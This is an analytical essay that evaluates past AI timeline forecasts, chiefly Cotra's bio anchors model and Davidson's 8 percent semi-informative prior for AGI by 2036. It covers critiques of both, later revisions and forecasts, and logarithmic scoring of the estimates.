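Other evidence favored a later date. Language models had found fewer commercial uses than Cotra expected, and a 2022 paper on a model called Chinchilla had shown that large models should train on more data than she had assumed. One reader found it odd that this result could push her forecast later, since it also showed how to get better models from the same computation. It could do so because Cotra had based the network's size on a comparison with the brain, and a network of that size now seemed to need more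 data.

Cotra's new curve oddly gave transformative AI a 23 percent chance of arriving between 2036 and 2040 if it had not arrived before, but only a 20 percent chance in the whole decade after 2040. She attributed the drop to spending, which she said was rising quickly from a low level and could not keep doing so for decades.

The revision raised the probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, roughly tripling the odds. Cotra attributed most of the change to further thought and discussion, not to events since 2020. She worried that she might have revised too little, because a large change could make her earlier work look unreasonable. She also worried that she might have revised too much, because most of her friends expected AI soon and she rarely heard from people who thought her dates too early.

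### Which input did the damage

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), Scott Alexander writes that by early 2026 Cotra's original median looked about twenty years too late. He credits the model with foreseeing that AI would improve mainly through larger amounts of computation, and thinks its forecasts of spending and chip prices were fairly close. He attributes the error to Cotra's assumption that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, whereas Epoch AI measured about 200 percent, or a tripling. Later research found that measured progress is much slower on easy tasks, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, than on hard ones, and the ImageNet study used an easy task.

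Alexander took the figures from a 2025 report card by John Crox on a newer model by Davidson, which extended Cotra's approach to include AI speeding up its own development. *Takeoff speeds update*, apparently the same report card, says that this model assumed growth in effective compute of about 2.5-fold a year. Effective compute is the physical computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Alexander puts the measured growth at 10.7-fold. (He gives the assumed growth as 3.6-fold, but that is his figure for measured growth in physical computation alone.)

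In Cotra's model, training a brain-sized network that gets feedback within hours or days takes 3 × 10³⁴ operations, 11 orders of magnitude more than the roughly 3 × 10²³ used for GPT-3. At 2.5-fold growth a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, closing that gap would take about 28 years.

| Growth rates used | Algorithms | Physical computation | Effective compute | Gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both as assumed | 1.3-fold | 1.9-fold | 2.5-fold | 2048 |
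| Measured rate for computation only | 1.3-fold | 3.6-fold | 4.7-fold | 2036 |
| Measured rate for algorithms only | 3-fold | 1.9-fold | 5.8-fold | 2034 |
| Both as measured | 3-fold | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | 2031 |

This calculation leaves out several features of Cotra's model, including a limit on how far algorithms could improve, and its assumed rates come from Davidson's newer model. But it supports Alexander's claim that correcting the error about algorithms alone would have brought the forecast close to current ones. It also shows that correcting the errors about physical computation alone would have helped almost as much, because several modest errors in spending, chip prices and the length of training runs all went in the same direction.

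Alexander also leaves something out when he writes that Davidson's newer model gives AGI in 2030 once it uses Epoch AI's numbers. According to *Takeoff speeds update*, those numbers alone move full automation of the economy only from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change comes from an estimate that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. If systems of that size could already do that much, full automation should need about 2 × 10³² operations instead of 10³⁶. This lower requirement alone moves the date to 2032, and the two changes together move it to late 2028. Crox admitted that the 2.5 percent was hard to establish from data.

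Some critics had noticed weak points much earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that the forecast of algorithmic progress relied on one paper about image recognition. Marius Hobbhahn, who works on AI safety at Apollo Research, changed the inputs in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* and got a median date of 2036. He also thought the forecast was overconfident because the model used single values for uncertain quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress.

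Kokotajlo recalls adjusting each input in Cotra's spreadsheet and getting a median of about 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had rejected the whole method when the report came out, distrusted the model because of this flexibility. If the same model can give 2030 or 2050, the forecaster may be choosing inputs that match an intuition. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions.

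A reader of Alexander's essay raised a similar doubt about Cotra, suggesting that social pressure may have favoured a respectable date and that a better estimate of algorithmic progress would only have led her to adjust something else. Alexander thought this unlikely because the ImageNet study was practically the only one available and most of Cotra's other inputs had held up. The reader pointed out that Cotra's 2022 revision gave about five reasons for earlier dates, none of which was simply faster algorithmic progress.

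The reader was right that Cotra had more room for choice than Alexander acknowledged. Her two main reasons for moving to an earlier date in 2022 concerned what transformative AI would have to do and how it would learn, and she could have considered both in 2020. She could therefore have reasonably reached an earlier date without assuming faster algorithmic progress, though this doesn't show that social pressure decided her original date.

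It may also be too soon to call the 2052 median wrong. Cotra's milestone requires the world economy to grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, and no such growth has begun. One commenter still considered a median of about 2050 reasonable for this milestone and gave 2045 as his own. Alexander treats the 2052 median as a forecast of AGI, which could arrive long before such growth.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

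Cotra now works at METR. In January 2026 she published forecasts for the end of the year, and most of her medians have turned out slightly too low.

| | January forecast for end of 2026 | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 50 percent time horizon | 24 hours | up to 27 hours by November |
| Best score on Epoch AI's index | 169 | 174 in November |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $110 billion | $100 billion by July for OpenAI and Anthropic alone |
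| AI can write a paper worthy of a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal | probably not | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in September |

She expected about four in five of her predictions about AI's remaining limitations to be correct, so her error about mathematics was surprising, but not extremely so.

Within weeks, she thought her software forecast was much too cautious. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she noted that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached a time horizon of about 12 hours, although the plausible range was 5 to 66 hours. She now guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She argued partly that people can usually divide a project of several months into shorter tasks. Teams of AI agents might do the same, so a system that could reliably manage two weeks of work might be able to keep working almost indefinitely.

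METR's figure of 27 hours, though measured on harder tasks, is much closer to her January forecast than to the revised one, so her revision seems to have been too large.

In January Cotra also gave a 10 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026. Some forecasters who expected AGI sooner than she did thought this was too high. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* she kept the 10 percent estimate, thought full automation much more likely within three to five years, and wrote that she no longer saw a solid trend that ruled it out in the near future.

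### What using evidence about AI changed

Davidson's 2021 estimate of 8 percent for 2036 and the 17 percent from Cotra's model suggest that using technical research on AI would have roughly doubled Davidson's figure, multiplying the odds by about 2.4. Raising his estimate to 50 percent would require multiplying the odds by about 11.5, which leaves a further factor of nearly 5. By this measure, ignoring AI research accounts for about a third of the gap between Davidson's estimate and 50 percent, and the rest of the gap also separates Cotra's model from 50 percent. If the 15 percent implied by LEAP's experts is right, however, Cotra's original figure needs no correction.

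The comparison is imperfect because the milestones differ and Davidson borrowed Cotra's evolution benchmark for part of his calculation. Cotra's model also made little use of evidence about what AI systems could do. She wrote in 2022 that her method depended more on estimates of the brain's computation than on how impressive existing models were, and that she had been unsure what it implied for AI systems' abilities in the next few years. The gap between 8 and 17 percent therefore mostly reflects knowledge of how people train AI systems. Later forecasts did use evidence of these abilities. For example, Crox used the share of research tasks that AI could already do to lower the estimate of the computation needed.

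Correcting the two forecasters' shared beliefs about computation and algorithms with measured growth rates brings the date forward by 17 years in the simple version of Cotra's model above, but hardly moves Davidson's estimate. Ignoring AI systems therefore did more harm to the 2021 estimate than the gap between 8 and 17 percent suggests, because it also meant that better data on computation and algorithms could not make the model's date much earlier.

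## Whether the estimate was reasonable on what was known in 2021

Davidson's 8 percent was a reasonable estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 for someone who had not yet looked at AI systems. Most readers care about the chance given all the evidence, and 8 percent was probably too low for that even in March 2021, because public evidence already pointed to a higher figure. It was not far too low by the standards of the time, since most people who used that evidence ended up between 10 and 20 percent.

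### The case for the estimate, with replies

Davidson offered the figure as a prior and suggested that someone who starts from, say, 5 percent should then ask whether the remaining evidence points higher, lower or in no clear direction. This order has some merit, because a person who judges everything at once, soon after an impressive demonstration, may not notice how much of the forecast comes from the demonstration.

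The reply to this defence uses a condition that Davidson himself set, that such a prior may not be useful if the evidence it excludes is "highly reliable and informative". One of his examples was a large civilisation on Mars. We would presumably see clear signs long before one existed, so the absence of signs is better evidence about the next few decades than the number of years that have passed without one. The method would then be better suited to forecasting when the first signs will appear. The prior's value in 2021 therefore depends on whether AI already showed such signs and whether anyone could interpret them.

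Davidson also said what he had left out, and listed it as the first reason for caution in the summary that Open Philanthropy published. He therefore didn't mislead anyone, but disclosing the omission doesn't make the estimate more accurate. Readers also had to do most of the adjusting themselves, because his appendix on other evidence describes which way each kind might move the estimate but not how far.

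The one adjustment he did calculate, ruling out AGI until the end of 2025, lowered the estimate to 4.6 percent. This implies that the model gave AGI about a 3.5 percent chance of arriving between 2021 and 2025. When those years are ruled out, the formula spreads their probability over all later years, including the centuries after 2100, and the possibility that AGI never arrives. Very little of it goes to the years 2026 to 2036.

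That is correct for someone who has learned only that AGI is not imminent. But someone who thought in 2021 that AI was weak and improving fast should have moved much of the lost probability into the following decade. Moving all of it there would have kept the estimate at 8 percent. So a reader who followed Davidson's simplest advice for including evidence about AI would have reached a lower estimate than the evidence justified.

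Davidson's range of 1 to 18 percent for the probability of AGI by 2036 covers disagreement about the inputs but makes no allowance for the evidence he left out, so there was no reason to expect a better-informed forecast to fall inside it. His defenders can still point out that the range gave readers little reason to dismiss AGI by 2036.

The strongest argument is that past failure can't justify a figure below about 5 percent, but this answers only the objection that the estimate was too high. In the same model, past failure also tends to keep the probability below 15 percent, so anyone who relies on the lower limit has to explain why the upper limit doesn't apply.

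Finally, the forecast has not resolved. According to Wiblin, Toby Ord still had a median of 2038 in August 2026 for AI that could take over the world and at least double the pace of scientific progress, though he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months. If Ord's median is about right, 2036 could easily pass without AGI. Even so, a forecast can favor the right outcome for poor reasons, and Ord's probability of AGI by 2036 is presumably several times Davidson's.

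### Whether the recluse should have said more than 8 percent

One can also accept Davidson's rules but dispute the number he got from them. He acknowledged that his model leaves out an inference the recluse could have made. People are less likely to devote money and careers to a field that is getting nowhere, so the rapid growth in AI researchers was evidence that earlier research had gone well. The model counts this growth only as additional attempts. The recluse would have to be careful, since a field can also grow because it is fashionable or because its products sell, but the inference would raise the estimate.

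The forecaster Nuño Sempere raised another problem in the comments on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021), the forum post announcing Davidson's work. Davidson had rejected Laplace's rule partly because AGI is "highly ambitious". Sempere suspected that we know this only because 65 years of work have failed to produce it. If so, Davidson had counted the same failures twice, once when he chose a low first-trial probability and again when he updated on them. The organisers of the Dartmouth conference had not thought the problem so hard, since they proposed that ten men could make a significant advance in a single summer.

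Davidson replied that "highly ambitious" would have been a fair description in 1956 too, since AGI would automate nearly all labour. He said the optimism at Dartmouth was some reason for a higher first-trial probability, though not for Laplace's 50 percent. He conceded that his knowledge of the failures might have influenced his preferred range, and that if it had, the range was too conservative. Even tripling the first-trial probability to 1/100, however, raises the overall estimate only to about 10 percent.

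Sempere would still have been tempted to use Laplace's rule, which he calculated gives about a 10 percent chance of AGI by 2036 if one rules out AGI until 2028. On the same assumption, Davidson's estimate was about 4 percent, with 9 percent at the top of the range. Davidson's 8 percent figure isn't directly comparable because, as he pointed out, it ruled out AGI only until the end of 2020.

Sempere also wondered whether the record of failure can be trusted. If someone had built a highly dangerous AGI decades ago, there might be no one left to ask the question, so people who can ask it will always see only failures. That would be a reason to give the failures less weight, but ignoring them entirely raises Davidson's calendar-year figure only from 4.2 to 5.1 percent.

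Another reader made a similar but more radical argument. As AGI gets closer, more people wonder when it will arrive. If their number grows exponentially until AGI appears, half of them live within the last doubling, so anyone who asks should suspect that AGI is about one doubling away. This assumes that the person asking is a random member of the whole group, past and future. Researchers in the 1960s could have reasoned the same way and would have been wrong.

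These objections suggest that a careful recluse might have said 10 percent, or perhaps 12. None of them supports an estimate near 50 percent, and the larger dispute is about evidence the recluse never saw.

### What was public in March 2021

In January 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that a language model's errors in predicting text shrink in a regular way as its size, training data and training computation increase. A few months later OpenAI presented GPT-3, which could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples, without separate training for each task. These results suggested that one method might produce many abilities if developers kept spending more on it. The recluse knew how much computation GPT-3 had used, but not what the model could do.

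This evidence also changes how one should interpret the decades of failure. Karnofsky noted in 2021 that machine-learning models had come within range of the size of insect brains, and performed well on relatively difficult tasks, only in the previous decade or so. If ability depends heavily on size, most earlier machines were far too small to succeed, and their failures are weak evidence about larger ones. A forecaster who believed this could have chosen a late start date and a high first-trial probability. With those choices and fast growth in research and computation, Davidson's framework gives 12 to 28 percent.

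Critics argue that Davidson excluded the most informative evidence available just as it was becoming much more informative. His defenders can reply that nobody knew how to derive a date for AGI from it. Models' errors in predicting text were falling regularly, but this did not show how small those errors would have to be before a model could run a company or do research. Davidson saw potential signs of generality in some systems, but he listed many things they were not close to doing, including being a good parent. One participant in the discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled that many senior researchers, even at OpenAI, were unsure whether their methods would scale.

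People who did use the evidence gave forecasts with only modestly higher odds than Davidson's 8 percent. Cotra's overall estimate of 15 percent has twice the odds, and the 20 percent implied by a survey of AI researchers has almost three times the odds. But Cotra also thought that anything from about 2 to 45 percent by 2036 could be defensible, as *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* (2022) points out. The top of that range has more than nine times the odds of 8 percent. So someone who read the evidence boldly in 2020 could have given a much higher forecast than Davidson's, but one a quarter as high as his could also have been defended.

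### Whether shared errors are an excuse

Most forecasts from the period were too low, including the XPT superforecasters' predictions of AI test scores. Their predictions of training costs were further off. A commenter in the same discussion recalled that in 2022 the superforecasters expected the largest training runs to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050. xAI had probably passed the 2050 figure by 2025. Cotra's report had predicted a $1 billion run in 2025, which was too high, but by a much smaller factor.

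People who followed AI closely did better than the superforecasters at predicting when an AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Paul Christiano gave an 8 percent chance of a gold by 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky gave 16 percent, and the superforecasters gave 2.3 percent. An AI did reach gold by then, but even Yudkowsky, who was much more alarmed about AI than most, had thought it unlikely.

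If nearly everyone underestimated AI, the evidence in 2021 may have been hard to read, and Davidson can't be blamed for missing what better-placed people also missed. Or the forecasters may have copied one another's caution, in which case their agreement is weak evidence that the estimate was reasonable. Both are probably true to some extent. But Open Philanthropy's influence doesn't explain the superforecasters' errors, since they expected considerably less from AI than its staff did. The commenter who recalled their spending forecasts also wrote that advisers to Open Philanthropy had earned unusually high investment returns by betting that AI would progress faster than the markets expected.

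Yudkowsky (2025) is much less forgiving in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He accuses Open Philanthropy and parts of the effective altruism movement of reaching bad timelines by invalid reasoning, promoting them publicly, and letting them control funding. His main example is Cotra's median, but his objection to false precision also applies to Davidson's prior. He recalls telling Cotra that neither of them knew the answer, that her premises were clearly false, and that if she insisted on knowing the direction of her error, her dates were too late. He thinks it is better to say "I don't know" than to say a lot of wrong things.

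Davidson could answer that the 8 percent expresses ignorance about when AGI will arrive. The framework gives substantial probability both to AGI within decades and to AGI after centuries because the recluse can't tell which is right. A grant-maker without an estimate still has to decide what to fund. One person in the discussion defended this kind of modelling as the worst way to predict timelines except for all the others. Another asked whether it would still be a mistake to rely heavily on an argument that is somewhat crazy in absolute terms, even if no better one is available. The reply was "Hmm, maybe?", followed by a question about what the alternative would be.

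A messy alternative in 2021 was to publish the prior together with a rough estimate of how far GPT-3 and similar evidence should move it. That estimate would have been subjective, but the 1 in 300 figure was subjective too.

### How readers used the number

Karnofsky, whose organisation published the report, used the 8 percent much as Davidson intended. In *Forecasting transformative AI: what's the burden of proof?* (2021), Karnofsky compared such a prior to the natural response to a founder who claims that their start-up will be the next Google. Almost no start-ups become Google, so the founder needs to show what makes this one different. Karnofsky asked whether forecasts of transformative AI this century needed equally strong support. He found Davidson's probabilities lower than his own but "not much lower", and concluded that the burden of proof was not enormous.

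This is true for 2036 but rather generous for later years. For each date, the table shows how many times more likely the rest of Karnofsky's evidence would have to be if AI arrived by then than if it didn't.

| By | Davidson's prior | Karnofsky's own view | Factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | more than 10% | more than 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | about 50% | about 7 |
| 2100 | 20% | about two thirds | about 8 |

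A factor of 7 or 8 is possible, but it means that most of Karnofsky's confidence that transformative AI would arrive this century came from other evidence, such as Cotra's model. But he also knew that economic growth in rich countries was stagnating, when it should perhaps have been speeding up if transformative AI were near. This made him especially sceptical that it would arrive by 2036.

Other readers treated the prior as one more forecast to average with the rest. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI Timelines* fitted curves to the forecasts of Davidson, Cotra and AI researchers, then combined them in several ways, which gave probabilities between 8 and 19 percent by 2036. It found Karnofsky's figures consistent with these sources but asked how much weight he had given each.

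Averaging is a doubtful way to use a prior. Suppose the evidence about AI should raise a prior of 8 percent to 20 percent. Averaging the two figures gives 14 percent, which treats the recluse's ignorance as evidence against AGI. Averaging makes sense only as a hedge against the evidence-based model being wrong. If there is an even chance that Cotra's model is worthless, half of the weight should go to whatever one would believe without it. Davidson seems to have had something like this in mind, since he said he would put some weight on each approach in forming an overall view.

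It is harder to tell whether the low figure affected funding. According to one commenter below Yudkowsky's post, many Open Philanthropy staff expected AGI sooner than the published medians, and most of the AI safety money went to projects aimed at early AGI or a high risk of catastrophe because staff thought those cases were easier to influence. Another commenter recalled a confidential talk in 2018 at which people close to the organisation took short timelines seriously but did not want to encourage others to build AI. If these recollections are accurate, the organisation did not treat 8 percent as its final answer, though outsiders who read only the published reports could not have known that.

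### Davidson's later work

Davidson had begun working from very different evidence before the end of 2021. His 2023 report was about AI speeding up its own development, and an engineer who helped with it wrote that the basic model and argument existed in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features and responding to feedback, and the report came out about two months after ChatGPT. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, adding AI's effect on its own development to Cotra's model moved the median date for AGI from 2053 to 2043.

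In a 2023 interview on the *80,000 Hours podcast*, Davidson said that by the time AI can do 20 percent of the cognitive tasks in the economy, it may already do 40 or 50 percent of the tasks in AI research. He said that going from 20 to 100 percent of all cognitive tasks could then easily take only a year, and called this "kind of the default". In his 2021 model, nothing can speed up this last stage.

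In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used a simple model of Davidson's that gives superintelligence in about a year if AI research on software alone can sustain an acceleration. The model does not show that this condition holds, so its result is not Davidson's probability of AGI by any date.

None of this is a retraction of the 8 percent estimate. Davidson commented directly on the estimate in March 2021, when he said his range might be too conservative, while the later models address different questions using evidence that the estimate excluded by design. Still, they suggest that he did not think it best to stop at the outside view.

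### How large a surprise would be

Davidson's estimate of 8 percent corresponds to odds of 8 to 92. Raising it to 80 percent, or odds of 4 to 1, would take evidence about 46 times as likely to appear if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it is not. Raising it to 20 percent would take evidence only about 3 times as likely.

A coherent forecaster who gives AGI by 2036 an 8 percent chance has at most a 10 percent chance of ever raising that estimate to 80 percent. Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures, all equally likely given what the forecaster knows. AGI arrives by 2036 in 80 of them. Among the futures in which the forecaster's estimate at some point reaches 80 percent, AGI must arrive in at least 80 percent. Since AGI arrives in only 80 futures altogether, the estimate can reach 80 percent in at most 100 of the 1,000.

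| Starting forecast | Factor needed to reach 20% | Factor needed to reach 80% | Greatest chance of ever reaching 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 396 | 1.25% |
| 8% | 2.9 | 46 | 10% |
| 18% | 1.1 | 18 | 22.5% |

If one person had moved from 8 to 80 percent, this would be some evidence that the starting point was too low, but not overwhelming, because things with a 10 percent chance happen fairly often. A move to 80 percent from Davidson's lowest figure of 1 percent would be much stronger evidence.

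These numbers are only a rough guide, because no single person went from 8 percent to 80. Davidson's recluse has gone down to about 4.5 percent by the end of 2026, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters, who may well be near 80 percent for 2036, never started from 8. The 10 percent limit applies to one person who updates on new evidence, not to the gap between two people when one has agreed not to look at most of the evidence.

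Some of the evidence behind the factor of 46 was already available in 2021. If a forecaster who used everything known that March should have said 20 percent, the excluded evidence accounts for a factor of 2.9, and news since 2021 has to account for the remaining factor of 16. That forecaster could have had up to a 25 percent chance of later reaching 80 percent, which makes the later news considerably less surprising.

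By contrast, the recluse's odds have fallen by almost half because AGI did not arrive between 2021 and 2026. To raise the probability from 4.5 percent to 80 percent, the evidence about AI systems would have to multiply the odds by about 85. Reaching the 15 percent implied by the answers of LEAP's experts would require a factor of only about 4, so the size of the surprise depends heavily on which of today's forecasters is right.

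### Scoring the forecast

Forecasters often grade probabilities with the logarithmic score. A forecast's score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so lower scores are better and a confident error scores very badly.

| Forecast of AGI by 2036 | Cost if AGI arrives by then | Cost if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.01 |
| 8% | 2.53 | 0.08 |
| 18% | 1.71 | 0.20 |
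| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 1.61 |

If AGI comes by 2036, Davidson's 8 percent forecast will receive a logarithmic scoring penalty of 2.53, compared with 0.69 for a 50 percent forecast. If it doesn't come, the penalties will be 0.08 and 0.69. Forecasting 8 percent instead of 50 could therefore increase the penalty by about three times as much as it could reduce it. The 8 percent forecast has the better expected score if the probability of AGI by 2036 is below 25 percent, and the 50 percent forecast has the better one if the probability is above that.

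By this test, someone who accepts the LEAP experts' 15 percent should still prefer Davidson's number to even odds. Its expected penalty is 0.45, barely worse than the 0.42 for a forecast of exactly 15 percent. For someone who puts AGI by 2036 at 80 percent, Davidson's number has an expected penalty of 2.04, about three times that of even odds.

But the score treats 8 percent as a final forecast, and one event is a poor test of a method for producing priors. A better test, which Davidson suggested as future work, would be to list the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter most in the twentieth century and see how well his method would have predicted them. One could also test the method on other technologies that don't yet exist. A reader of his forum post proposed mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead, and Davidson agreed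 that the framework could handle them. If he gave 8 percent to each of fifty such goals, about four should succeed by their deadlines. If none or a dozen did, that would be a reason to distrust the method, whatever happens with AGI.
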